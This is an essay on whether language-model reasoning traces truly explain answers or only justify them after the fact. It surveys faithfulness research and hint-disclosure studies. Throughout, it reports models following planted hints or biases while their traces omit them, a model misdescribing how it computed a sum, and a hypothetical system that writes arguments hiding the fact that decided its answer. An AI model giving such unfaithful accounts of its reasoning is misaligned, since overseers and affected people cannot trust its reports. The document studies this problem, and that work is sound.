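# Intrinsically explainable reasoning in language models, and how it differs from justifying an answer

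## What is an intrinsically explainable chain of reasoning?

Many large language models write out a series of steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer a question. A chain of reasoning is intrinsically explainable if its stated steps explain the answer, with no need for a separate explanation. Researchers disagree about whether the traces of current models have this property. Some hold that they do, because a reader can see each logical link and judge how sure each step is. Others reply that a trace is often a post-hoc justification, meaning text that argues for an answer some other process had already determined.

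Take an invented airline policy. A passenger claims compensation, and a model writes four premises:

- P1: The flight was more than three hours late.
- P2: The cause was a crew shortage.
- P3: A crew shortage is not an extraordinary circumstance.
- P4: The airline compensates delays of more than three hours that have no extraordinary cause.

The model concludes that the claim is payable. The argument is clear and the conclusion follows, but these four lines may not be why the model answered "payable." Whether they are depends on how such a model produces text.

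### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes one more. The program appends the new token and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $S_0$ is the user's input, $M$ is the model and $\oplus$ joins the new token to the end of the sequence. Information passes from one run to the next only through the tokens. (Real systems also cache intermediate results to save time, but the cache holds nothing that the model could not recompute from the tokens.) Each run can also do only a limited amount of computation, so a long problem needs several runs, with partial results on the page in between.

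A trace can improve accuracy because later runs of the model can read what earlier runs wrote. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model first writes that the third side is 13 cm. Later runs can then read the 13 and add it to the other two sides.

So a model can use its trace to reach an answer even if the trace doesn't record all of the computation. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person in a room with a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word each time. That person might do several sums mentally and write down only the result, or use private abbreviations that a visitor would misread. They also describe a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5,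 14, 42. The program needs every earlier number to compute the next one, but the list doesn't include the rule, so a reader could only guess it. A variant of the program might add ten to each number before storing it and subtract ten before using it. It would work just as well, but its list would begin 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and would mislead anyone who took the numbers literally.

The variant shows what is possible, not what models actually do. Levy and colleagues themselves suggest that training on huge amounts of ordinary language may incline models to use words in their ordinary sense.

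There is better evidence that models do a lot of computation in a single run. Current models have many components that compute in parallel, and a linear narrative can follow only one of their routes at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. According to Barez and colleagues, the model added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it had found the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying digits. It gave that description after the answer, so this is an example of an incorrect later report rather than an incorrect reasoning trace. Still, it gives some idea of how much computation can go into one token. Much of the other evidence for parallel routes comes from fairly small models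 and may not apply exactly to large ones.

### Understandable by design, or explained afterwards

Before language models produced reasoning traces, Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished two meanings of interpretability. One is transparency, an understanding of how the model works. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person could take the input and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. The other is post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a model without necessarily revealing its mechanism. Lipton's examples include a system in which one model chose actions in a game and another, trained on explanations from human players, described the strategy in words. Those descriptions might be plausible but not reflect how the first model chose its actions.

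In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that for decisions such as bail or parole, developers should use models simple enough to "provide their own explanations" instead of attaching a second, explanatory model to an opaque one. Rudin reasons that if the second model matched the first everywhere, it could replace it, so it must be wrong somewhere. Even where the two models' outputs agree, the explanation can be false. For example, if a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, and both correlate with race in the data, an explanatory model that used race could reproduce most of the predictions. Its explanation would mislead a defendant about how the system reached its decision.

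A reasoning trace doesn't fit neatly on either side of this divide. The model that answers also writes the trace, and its later tokens can depend on the earlier ones, so the objection to a second model does not directly apply. But no one can step through the calculations behind each token. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, describe a similar split in an earlier kind of system, which turned a question into a short program (find the numbers, filter them, take the largest). A person could read the program, but how the network had produced it was not necessarily interpretable.

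Surveys disagree about whether chain-of-thought is intrinsically interpretable. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) classifies it as intrinsic and describes the steps as revealing the model's internal reasoning. It contrasts chain-of-thought with tools such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate after the fact how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test: a method is intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the critical path of the computation, so that modifying them directly alters the output. Its catalogue of 35 entries does not include chain-of-thought. A trace could pass this test if the model computes its answer through it, but that has to be checked case by case.

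### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. An explanation can have either one without the other. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because someone such as a judge could rely on it.

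Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented example to show how easily a test can confuse plausibility with faithfulness. A system highlights words in its input to explain its decisions. It highlights random content words when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the highlights that look sensible, and they make better decisions with the system than without it. Yet none of the highlights accurately describes how the system reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg also want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

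They also warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim people must verify before they trust it. Their example is attention, a mechanism inside language models that assigns weights to the words of the input. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on its faithfulness. Five years later, the survey by Bilal and colleagues still presents attention weights as built-in explanations, in the same section as chain-of-thought.

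Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than requiring it to be perfect. Any explanation short enough to be useful loses information, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample. The degree of faithfulness may differ between models, tasks and even single inputs.

### How much research relies on traces

Barez and colleagues tried to count the papers whose claims depend on faithful traces. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers on a preprint server, dated from 30 April 2024 to 5 June 2025, that were at least eight pages long and whose abstracts contained "CoT", "chain-of-thought" or "chain-based reasoning". A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then sorted the papers into five levels:

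- L0: no claim that traces make a model interpretable.
- L1: such language appears, but only as framing.
- L2: the paper presents traces to people as explanations, and nothing else in it depends on their being true.
- L3: part of the method treats the trace as a valid account of the model's process, for instance by diagnosing errors from it.
- L4: an argument about safety, oversight or deployment relies on the trace.

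GPT-4o received excerpts from each paper, up to 12,000 characters in total. These were the abstract, the opening of the introduction, the discussion or conclusion, the limitations, and the text around every sentence containing words such as "interpretability" or "transparency". Papers without such words were automatically assigned L0. To separate the upper levels from the lower ones, GPT-4o was told to consider which specific claims in the paper would become false if someone proved that traces do not reflect the model's computation.

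Of the papers, 18.6% were at L3 and 3.1% at L4, for a total of 21.7%. Another 15.2% were at L2. In the first version of the same paper, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) had reported that about 25% explicitly treated traces as an interpretability technique. In the newer count, the share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous systems (14 of 37). In law and finance it was 3 of 13, a sample too small to support much of a conclusion. The monthly figures did not decline over the period.

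Barez and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels by classifying 100 randomly chosen papers by hand, without seeing the labels. The two sets agreed to within one level for 80% of the papers. But GPT-4o placed ten papers at L3 or L4 that the human annotator did not. Nearly all of these used traces inside a method, for example as a training signal, and made no explicit claim about interpretability. If the sample resembled the full set, GPT-4o gave about 22 of its papers an L3 or L4 label, and the annotator rejected almost half of them. GPT-4o may also have placed some papers too low, which would offset some of this, and one can argue that a method which rewards individual reasoning steps tacitly relies on faithful traces. Even so, 21.7% is best treated as a rough estimate. Halving it would still leave about a hundred papers whose methods or safety arguments depend on the traces being true.

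### Four requirements

An intrinsically explainable chain of reasoning has to meet four requirements:

1. *Causal dependence.* The answer depends on the stated steps, so that changing them in relevant ways would change it.
2. *Completeness.* The trace leaves out nothing that was decisive for the answer.
3. *Premise links.* Each step names the earlier steps or facts it relies on, so that a reader can check the inference.
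4. *Step confidence.* Each step has a probability of being correct, given the premises it uses, and someone can assess that probability.

In the airline case, causal dependence means that editing P1 so that the flight is only one hour late should change the answer to "not payable". If the model still approves the claim no matter how we edit P1, P2 and P3, those lines did not produce the answer, even if they support it well.

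No trace could list everything that happens inside a model, so completeness has to require less than that. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that critics often confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness, the loss from compressing a distributed computation into a linear narrative. Barez and colleagues, whose earlier version they were answering, also accept that a faithful trace need not put every internal computation into words, and ask only for the critical causal factors. The airline trace can therefore omit how the model recognised the phrase "crew shortage", but not a fact about the passenger that changed the decision.

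Premise links let a reader check whether each inference is valid. P2 and P3 together imply an intermediate step, that the delay had no extraordinary cause, and this step implies the conclusion when combined with P1 and P4. A reader can confirm that both inferences are valid without knowing whether P3 is true. Step confidence is the estimated probability that a step is true. P1 is a matter of record and may deserve near certainty, while P3 is a reading of the policy on which staff might differ. A single figure for the whole answer would not show which steps are doubtful. The figures also need to be calibrated, so that about 80% of the steps given 80% confidence turn out to be correct.

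Barez and colleagues set out four criteria for a faithful trace, which partly overlap with the requirements above. Causal relevance means that each step affects the answer. If replacing P3 with its negation leaves the answer unchanged, P3 is not causally relevant. Causal dependence, in their sense, means that the conclusion depends on the reasoning. A series of correct steps can fail this criterion if they have nothing to do with the factors that led to the conclusion. The requirement of causal dependence above covers both criteria. Completeness is the same on both lists.

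Their fourth criterion is soundness, which means that the reasoning follows the proper standards, such as logic or the relevant law. They call it "not a strict requirement", because a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning faithfully, but a few lines later they describe all four criteria as jointly necessary. The first position seems better. Premise links are a weaker requirement than soundness. If a model wrongly counts a crew shortage as extraordinary but shows which premises led it there, a reader can find the mistake.

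Barez and colleagues have no criterion for step confidence; they set out to define faithfulness, not everything a user might want from an explanation. The training framework *ReFIne* (2025) does include it, defining trustworthy reasoning as a combination of explicitly linked steps, faithfulness and a self-assessment of each step.

The four requirements also need different kinds of evidence. A reader who has the airline's policy can check the premise links by reading the chain, and could test the confidence figures against a record of past claims. Causal dependence and completeness are facts about the model, so reading the chain cannot establish them.

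## How does explaining an answer differ from justifying it?

Suppose an airline tries out two systems on the same compensation claims. System A applies the policy by looking up the length and cause of the delay and checking whether the cause counts as extraordinary. System B approves members of the airline's loyalty programme, refuses everyone else, and then writes the best argument it can find for the decision. A member claims for a flight that a crew shortage delayed by four hours. Both systems print premises P1 to P4 from the earlier example, conclude that the claim is payable, and add the same confidence figures, such as 99% for P1 and 80% for P3.

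The two printouts are identical, so a reader can check the premise links in either one. B's confidence figures can also be well calibrated. If readings of the policy like P3 are correct about 80% of the time, 80% is the right figure for P3, whether or not P3 influenced the answer. But only A's printout explains the answer, because B's leaves out the one fact that decided the claim and lists four that had no effect on it.

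Whether a text is intrinsically explainable depends on how it relates to the process behind the answer. Clear links and stated confidence are features of the text alone, so a justification can have both without being intrinsically explainable. This argument shows that a well-structured trace is not enough, but it doesn't show that any real model works like System B. How often real models leave out what influenced their answers is a separate, empirical question.

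The difference between the systems shows up in other claims:

| Claim | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Crew shortage, member | Payable | Payable, with the same argument as A |
| Crew shortage, non-member | Payable | Not payable; argues that the shortage was extraordinary |
| Storm, member | Not payable | Payable; argues that the storm had passed before departure |
| Storm, non-member | Not payable | Not payable, with the same argument as A |

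Someone who took B's first printout as an explanation would wrongly expect B to pay the non-member in the second row. The refused passenger might also spend weeks disputing the meaning of "extraordinary", when being a member of the loyalty programme would have changed the answer.

### The order of writing

One might hope to rule out System B by making the model write its reasoning first. Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the answer and $e$ the explanatory text. A system that answers first produces an answer and a text with probability

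$$p(y \mid x)\,p(e \mid x, y)$$

It picks the answer from the input alone, then writes a text that fits both. The text can't affect the answer, which is already on the page. A system that reasons first produces them with probability

$$p(e \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, e)$$

Here the answer comes last and can depend on the text. *CRAFT* (Gajjar and Shah, 2026), a paper on small language models for managing mobile networks, uses this second formula to define reasoning that comes before a decision. Gajjar and Shah write that the trace "can be causally upstream" of the answer.

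"Can be" is the right wording because the last factor still contains $x$. The model has access to the whole claim, including the loyalty status, when it produces its answer, so it may compute $y$ from $x$ and ignore $e$. In that case, $p(y \mid x, e) = p(y \mid x)$ for every trace $e$ the model might write, and the trace has no influence on the answer.

A record of past claims would not reveal this. If a model settles on an answer from the loyalty status before it writes anything, then writes an argument to match and states the answer, the argument and the answer will agree every time. The same joint distribution of texts and answers can also be written in either of the two forms, so the formula alone does not show what caused what. To find out, someone has to intervene by keeping $x$, replacing $e$ with an altered text $e'$, and comparing $p(y \mid x, e')$ with $p(y \mid x, e)$. The earlier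 edit to P1 is such a test.

A model could pass this test and still omit the decisive fact from its trace. Suppose the loyalty status affects which argument the model writes, and the model then derives its answer from that argument. For a member whose flight met a storm, it writes that the storm had passed before departure and concludes that the claim is payable. Editing that line changes the answer, so the answer causally depends on it. But the trace is incomplete because it doesn't mention the loyalty status, which led the model to write that line.

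Barez and colleagues give an example that I would place here, though they use it to illustrate a failure of causal dependence.

In one test, the triangle problem includes a wrong hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. A model might copy 32 into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning the hint. The answer may well follow from that step, but the trace doesn't show that the 32 came from the hint.

Where a text appears also doesn't reliably show whether it explains an answer or justifies it. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, show an output from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, that includes an explicit guess in its reasoning section. The model then writes a confident, well-reasoned case for option C and gives C as its final answer. That case is a post-hoc justification because it comes after the guess, even though it comes before the final answer. A reader who saw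 only the text after the reasoning section would see no sign of the guess.

### Earlier work on machine-written explanations

Researchers distinguished explaining an answer from justifying it before chain-of-thought existed. In *Justification Narratives for Individual Classifications*, Biran and McKeown (2014) argued that people without technical training need a justification of a system's decision in their own terms more than an account of how the system made it. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks and colleagues (2016) separated "introspection" explanations, which describe what happened inside a network, from "justification" explanations, which describe how the visible evidence fits the answer. Their system named the species of a bird in a photograph and wrote a sentence supporting that answer, for example by mentioning the bird's red eyes. The part that wrote the sentence received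 both the image and the predicted species, so it was justifying an answer that had already been chosen. Neither group claimed that the text its system generated showed how the system had reached its decision.

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu and colleagues (2018) tried predicting a label both before and after writing an explanation. They collected human-written explanations for about 570,000 pairs of sentences, each labeled for whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. One of their models predicted the label and then wrote an explanation. Another wrote an explanation first, and a separate network predicted the label from that explanation alone. The separate network computes $p(y \mid e)$ instead of $p(y \mid x, e)$, so the label has to depend on the explanation. But this doesn't show why the first network wrote that explanation. The wording of an explanation of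 the form "someone who is asleep is not running" reveals the label "contradiction", so the first network may in effect have chosen the label already.

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2021) studied models that produce a label and an explanation together. They tested whether both got worse at the same point as noise was added to the input, and whether the same input words mattered to both. The models did well on both tests. Wiegreffe and colleagues treated this association as necessary for faithfulness but did not claim it was sufficient. Two outputs that depend on the same input will often vary together even if neither affects the other.

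### Having a reason and believing for that reason

Philosophers study a close counterpart to this problem, which they call the basing relation. It holds between a reason and a belief when a person holds the belief for that reason (*The Epistemic Basing Relation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, Korcz (1997) uses it to separate justified belief from merely justifiable belief, where a person has good enough reasons but has not connected them to the belief. Bondy and Carter point out in *Well-Founded Belief* that believing something for bad reasons doesn't make it false. Likewise, System B's decision on the member's crew-shortage claim is correct.

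The best-known case comes from Keith Lehrer. A lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone believes he committed an eighth. The lawyer has complete faith in fortune-telling cards, and believes the client is innocent of the eighth murder because the cards indicate it. Later the lawyer finds a complicated argument that shows the client is innocent. The lawyer recognises that the argument works, but the wish to have found the murderer is so strong that only the cards, and not the argument alone, could have produced the belief.

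Lehrer thought that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman was unconvinced because the belief came solely from the cards. Marshall Swain took a middle position. He counted the argument as a basis for the belief because it would have caused the belief if both the cards and the opposing wish had been absent. These philosophers disagree about whether the lawyer is entitled to the belief, but they can all accept that the cards caused it. Someone who wants to predict what the lawyer will think about the next client would need to know about the cards.

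Whether System B's printed argument counts as the basis of its answer depends on the theory of basing. On causal theories, it does not. Some rival theories are more lenient. One requires only that the person regard the reason as a good one. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes another, on which the basis of a belief depends on what the person would say in its defence if asked. System B would pass that test easily, because it is built to write a defence. Bondy also describes a dispositional theory, on which a belief rests on a reason if the person would tend to revise the belief on losing the reason. This is close to the editing test above. The requirement of causal dependence is in line with the causal and dispositional theories, which suits the purpose of learning how a system behaves. It does not require that language models have beliefs.

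Causal theories have a difficulty that also applies to reasoning traces. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, someone sees Sylvia, is startled, spills hot tea and comes to believe that their leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia caused the belief but was not a reason for it. A trace can also affect an answer without providing a reason for it, by giving the model more computation. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, let models solve problems they had previously failed. Deleting the dots would change the answers, even though the dots don't explain them. Causal dependence therefore has to concern *relevant* changes, meaning changes to what the steps assert.

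### Reasoning written backwards from the answer

Some reasoning traces are written to justify an answer that is already known. Developers often have questions and good answers without the reasoning that connects them. They can give a model both, ask it to write that reasoning, and train a second model on the result. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen et al., 2026) describes the resulting mismatch. The first model writes from $P(R \mid Q, A)$, where $Q$ is the question, $A$ the answer and $R$ the reasoning, but the second has to work without the answer, from $P(R \mid Q)$.

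They measured the influence of the visible answer in three ways. *Lexical anchoring* is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning, leaving out words already in the question. *Trajectory anchoring* measures how much more certain the model becomes about each next token when it can see the answer:

$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t=1}^{|R|}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, R_{[:t]})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{[:t]})\big)\Big]$$

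$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $R_{[:t]}$ is the reasoning so far. *Probabilistic anchoring* measures how much the reasoning helps predict the answer. Good reasoning also helps predict the answer, so a high score on this third measure is not a fault in itself.

An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end. In tests with Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, this slightly reduced lexical anchoring, from 41.9 to 40.2, but raised trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 52.5. The scale runs from reasoning written without the answer to the answer itself pasted in as reasoning. A stronger warning had much the same effect. The changes are modest, but someone checking only for leaked words would have seen an improvement even though the answer's influence on the writing grew. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who try not to think of a white bear and have to keep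 it in mind to do so. The results are consistent with that explanation, but Peng and colleagues did not test it.

A two-stage method worked better. The model first wrote an outline of abstract steps, such as "plan", "infer" and "evaluate", and then wrote the reasoning from the outline. Trajectory anchoring fell to 33.3. The model could still see the answer at both stages, so this method weakens the reasoning's dependence on the answer without removing it. The measures also can't establish with certainty that a text was written backward from its answer. With no special instructions, 38% of the traces scored low on both trajectory and probabilistic anchoring, although the model had written all of them with the answer in view.

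Training on backward-written reasoning may do harm. After training on 100,000 examples, Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from 70.0 to 33.3. With the best version of the outline method, it fell only to 44.2. But the training data contained little mathematics of that kind, and every version of the training lowered the score, so backward writing may account for only part of the loss. A fairer comparison used 16,000 training examples and a test of open-ended questions. Training on ordinary forward-written reasoning led to a slightly higher score (45.2) than training on backward-written reasoning (44.0).

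Gajjar and Shah also build their training data backwards, although they want reasoning that precedes and determines the decision. A large model receives network measurements with the correct label and writes a trace that justifies the label. The same model, under a different prompt, then receives the measurements and the trace without the label. If it recovers the label, the example goes into the training set. Gajjar and Shah regard this as a check that the trace is "causally informative", but the check is weak because the model might have found the label from the measurements alone, or copied it from a trace that contains it. Comparing the model's success with and without the trace would address the first problem.

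Their own results suggest that the first problem is real. On a task with four types of network traffic, a model with two billion parameters reached 77% accuracy when trained to give only labels and 81% when trained on the traces, so most of the correct answers were available without a trace. This doesn't show that the trained model ignores its reasoning. Although the training traces were written with the label known, the trained model doesn't see the label in advance and may well use what it writes.

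### What evidence would support calling it an explanation?

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, takes up a related question, about language models that explain *people's* decisions. Wang separates three achievements. A model may predict what people choose, it may write plausible reasons for their choices, or it may identify what actually produced them. Evidence for the first two is not evidence for the third, since a good predictor followed by a good storyteller would do just as well on both. Wang proposes four conditions for the stronger claim:

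1. It names what the explanation is supposed to get right, such as a preference, a rule or a pattern of attention.
2. The evidence rules out weaker rivals, such as a system that sees the choice and then writes reasons for it.
3. The tests suit the target. If the claim is that people fear losses, researchers should change what counts as a loss and see whether choices shift as predicted.
4. The claim extends only to the tasks and people that the researchers tested.

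Wang notes that a trace could be faithful to the model's computation and still be wrong about the person. The same conditions still work for a model's account of its own answers. In the airline example, the target would be the facts about a claim that decide the outcome, and the rival explanation would be that the system works like System B. A suitable test would change the loyalty status while keeping the flight details fixed, then do the reverse. A good result would support a conclusion about how that system handles delay compensation, but would be little evidence of how it handles lost luggage.

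Wang's second condition is the most useful here because many common evaluations fail it. System B's first printout would score the same as System A's on ratings of clarity, checks of logical validity and tests of calibration.

### When a justification is enough

People don't always need to know how a system reached its answer. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), Sophie Huiberts reported that OpenAI had released an AI-produced disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture held that the shortest route along the edges between any two corners of a polyhedron never needs more steps than some polynomial in its number of faces and dimensions. Gil Kalai also reported the result that month, in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...*. According to Huiberts, the proof passed Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.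 Once people have confirmed that the formal statement matches the conjecture, the result stands, whatever produced the proof. But the proof doesn't show how the system found it, which ideas it abandoned or why it tried this construction, so someone studying the system needs more than the proof.

An everyday argument protects a reader less than a valid proof does, even a reader who cares only about the conclusion, because a new fact can undo the argument but not the proof. For example, the case for paying a claim might fail once it emerges that the crew was short because a storm had stranded half of it. A system that starts from a conclusion and looks for support can easily leave such facts out, and each line it prints may still be true. So a reader who relies on a justification outside mathematics needs some way to find out what is missing.

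Barez and colleagues consider a medical example in which a model reaches a correct diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, then supports it with textbook knowledge. The text is unfaithful, but it can help a doctor verify the diagnosis. They warn that it may also encourage too much trust and hide systematic errors. Both points seem right, because the doctor can check this patient's diagnosis against the textbook but learns nothing about which future patients the model will get wrong.

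In US law on credit refusals, by contrast, the process is what matters. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give applicants specific reasons for a refusal. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that used a scoring system must disclose any principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if its connection to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. If an application passed an automatic scoring stage and an employee then refused it, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed, even if the scoring stage considered the same factors. A lender that worked like System B could not cite low income for a refusal it had based on something else, even if the income was too low.

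The regulation requires little else of the explanation. A lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A notice can therefore comply without giving an argument or confidence figures. The amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 appear to have left these requirements unchanged. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists changes on disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, but none to the notice of reasons.

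### People also rationalise

One objection is that this standard is too strict, because people don't meet it either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was best. They strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. In later experiments on "choice blindness", researchers secretly swapped the photograph a participant had chosen for another one, and many participants gave reasons for a choice they had not made. On this view, if we accept such reports from people, we should also accept them from models.

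Wang replies that the comparison supports caution. Psychologists treat people's reports about the causes of their behaviour as data, not as direct access to those causes, and the value of the reports depends on how they were collected and checked. Researchers could treat a model's trace the same way.

Barez and colleagues argue that a model's reasoning trace should meet a higher standard than a person's account of their own reasoning. One reason they give is that, in important matters, others can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, whereas people often use traces without any such check. This is a good reason to check traces, but it would apply equally to a person whose account nobody had checked. Barez and colleagues also argue that developers can train a model, even by accident, to keep its real objectives out of its trace, while people do not normally undergo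 training that separates their words from their thoughts. People do also learn which reasons sound acceptable, so the difference is one of degree, but training can act on a model far more directly.

The last reason Barez and colleagues give is that law and morality limit how far we may inspect a person's mind, while researchers may freely examine a model's internal activity. It is therefore reasonable to aim for a higher standard with models. Applying that standard is harder because, as they acknowledge, the most detailed methods for examining this activity require a lot of resources and work poorly on large models.

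## Do models state what moved their answers?

Changing the loyalty status on a claim would expose System B, and researchers use a similar test to check how complete language models' traces are. They add a cue to the prompt, so they know at least one thing that may have influenced the answer, and then look for it in the trace.

### The hint test

In the usual version, the cue is a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this procedure:

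1. The model answers the question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option. The prompt might state that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. The case counts only if the answer changed, and changed to the option in the hint.
4. A judge, which is another language model, reads the trace and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

If $a_0$ is the answer without the hint, $a_h$ the answer with it and $t$ the option it points to, the disclosure rate is

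$$\frac{\#(a_h = t,\ a_h \neq a_0,\ \text{trace acknowledges the hint})}{\#(a_h = t,\ a_h \neq a_0)}$$

The third step matters because a trace only has to mention what was decisive. If a model answers B both with and without a hint for C, the hint made no visible difference, so a trace that omits it leaves out nothing important. If the model answers C both times, nobody can tell whether the hint contributed. Only a change from B to C when the hint is added gives good reason to think the hint decided the answer.

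This filter can include answer changes that the hint didn't cause. A model that is unsure between B and C may switch for some unrelated reason, and omitting the hint from its trace would then be correct. The filter also excludes cases where the hint only made the model more confident in an answer it would have given anyway.

### How often models mention the hint

Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one condition, the correct option in the prompt's worked examples was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often picked the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The pattern never came up in the reasoning traces. When the bias pointed to a wrong answer, the traces contained detailed arguments for that answer.

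Those models had no special training in reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two that did, using six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. That may still be an improvement on ordinary models, since Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models mention cues much more often. Barez and colleagues give the figures as 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model without the reasoning training.

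Young tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights on 498 questions with hints. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning traces acknowledged the hints in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was almost unrelated to model size.

DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 39% in Chen and colleagues' study and 74.8% in Young's, but this difference doesn't show that disclosure has roughly doubled. Young's study used more explicit hints, its judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the company serving the model may have updated it. The average also depends on the mix of hints, since the two kinds that models acknowledged most often account for 59% of the changed answers.

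The choice of judge matters too. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the trace relied on the hint or merely mentioned it. A second method accepted any trace with certain keywords, such as "professor", and sent the rest to three other models.

| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, main judge | Acknowledged, second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
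| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the prompt lists this as the correct answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

In the professor row, nearly every trace that followed the hint mentioned it, but the main judge classified only about half as relying on it. A trace might mention the professor's opinion, include a plan to check it, and then give other reasons for choosing the same option. The result changes by more than 40 percentage points depending on whether the definition of disclosure includes such traces.

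Models disclosed hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that appealed to authority or consistency, according to the main judge's figures. Young cites a similar finding by Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If this pattern holds generally, tests that use alarming hints will overestimate how often traces mention ordinary influences.

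A user who sees only the final answer would learn much less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, but a final answer to a multiple-choice question may be too short to include it.

### Cues that arrive through tools

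A model working as an agent reads emails, notes and search results, any of which can influence it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. They asked the models for opinions on matters such as a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and supplied a cue about the user's views. The cue was either a plain summary of those views or raw material, such as Slack messages, from which the model could infer them. It appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result, with the same wording in both places.

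Gema and colleagues also applied a stricter test than mention, counting a trace only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the cue came from a tool (by 8 to 77 percentage points) and when they had to infer the preference. In the 11 models checked, most of the difference remained when comparing cues of similar clarity, so difficulty reading the raw material probably doesn't explain most of it.

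The study can mistake coincidence for influence. Each scenario appeared with both preferences, so a model that ignored the cue and always took a side would match it half the time. Pooled across models, between 43% and 58% of the answers matched. Gema and colleagues kept only cases in which the model had given no firm view without a cue, which helps but doesn't show that the cue moved each answer. If cues in tool results influence models less, more of the matches there would be coincidences, and traces that didn't mention the cue would be accurate. This could explain part of the gap.

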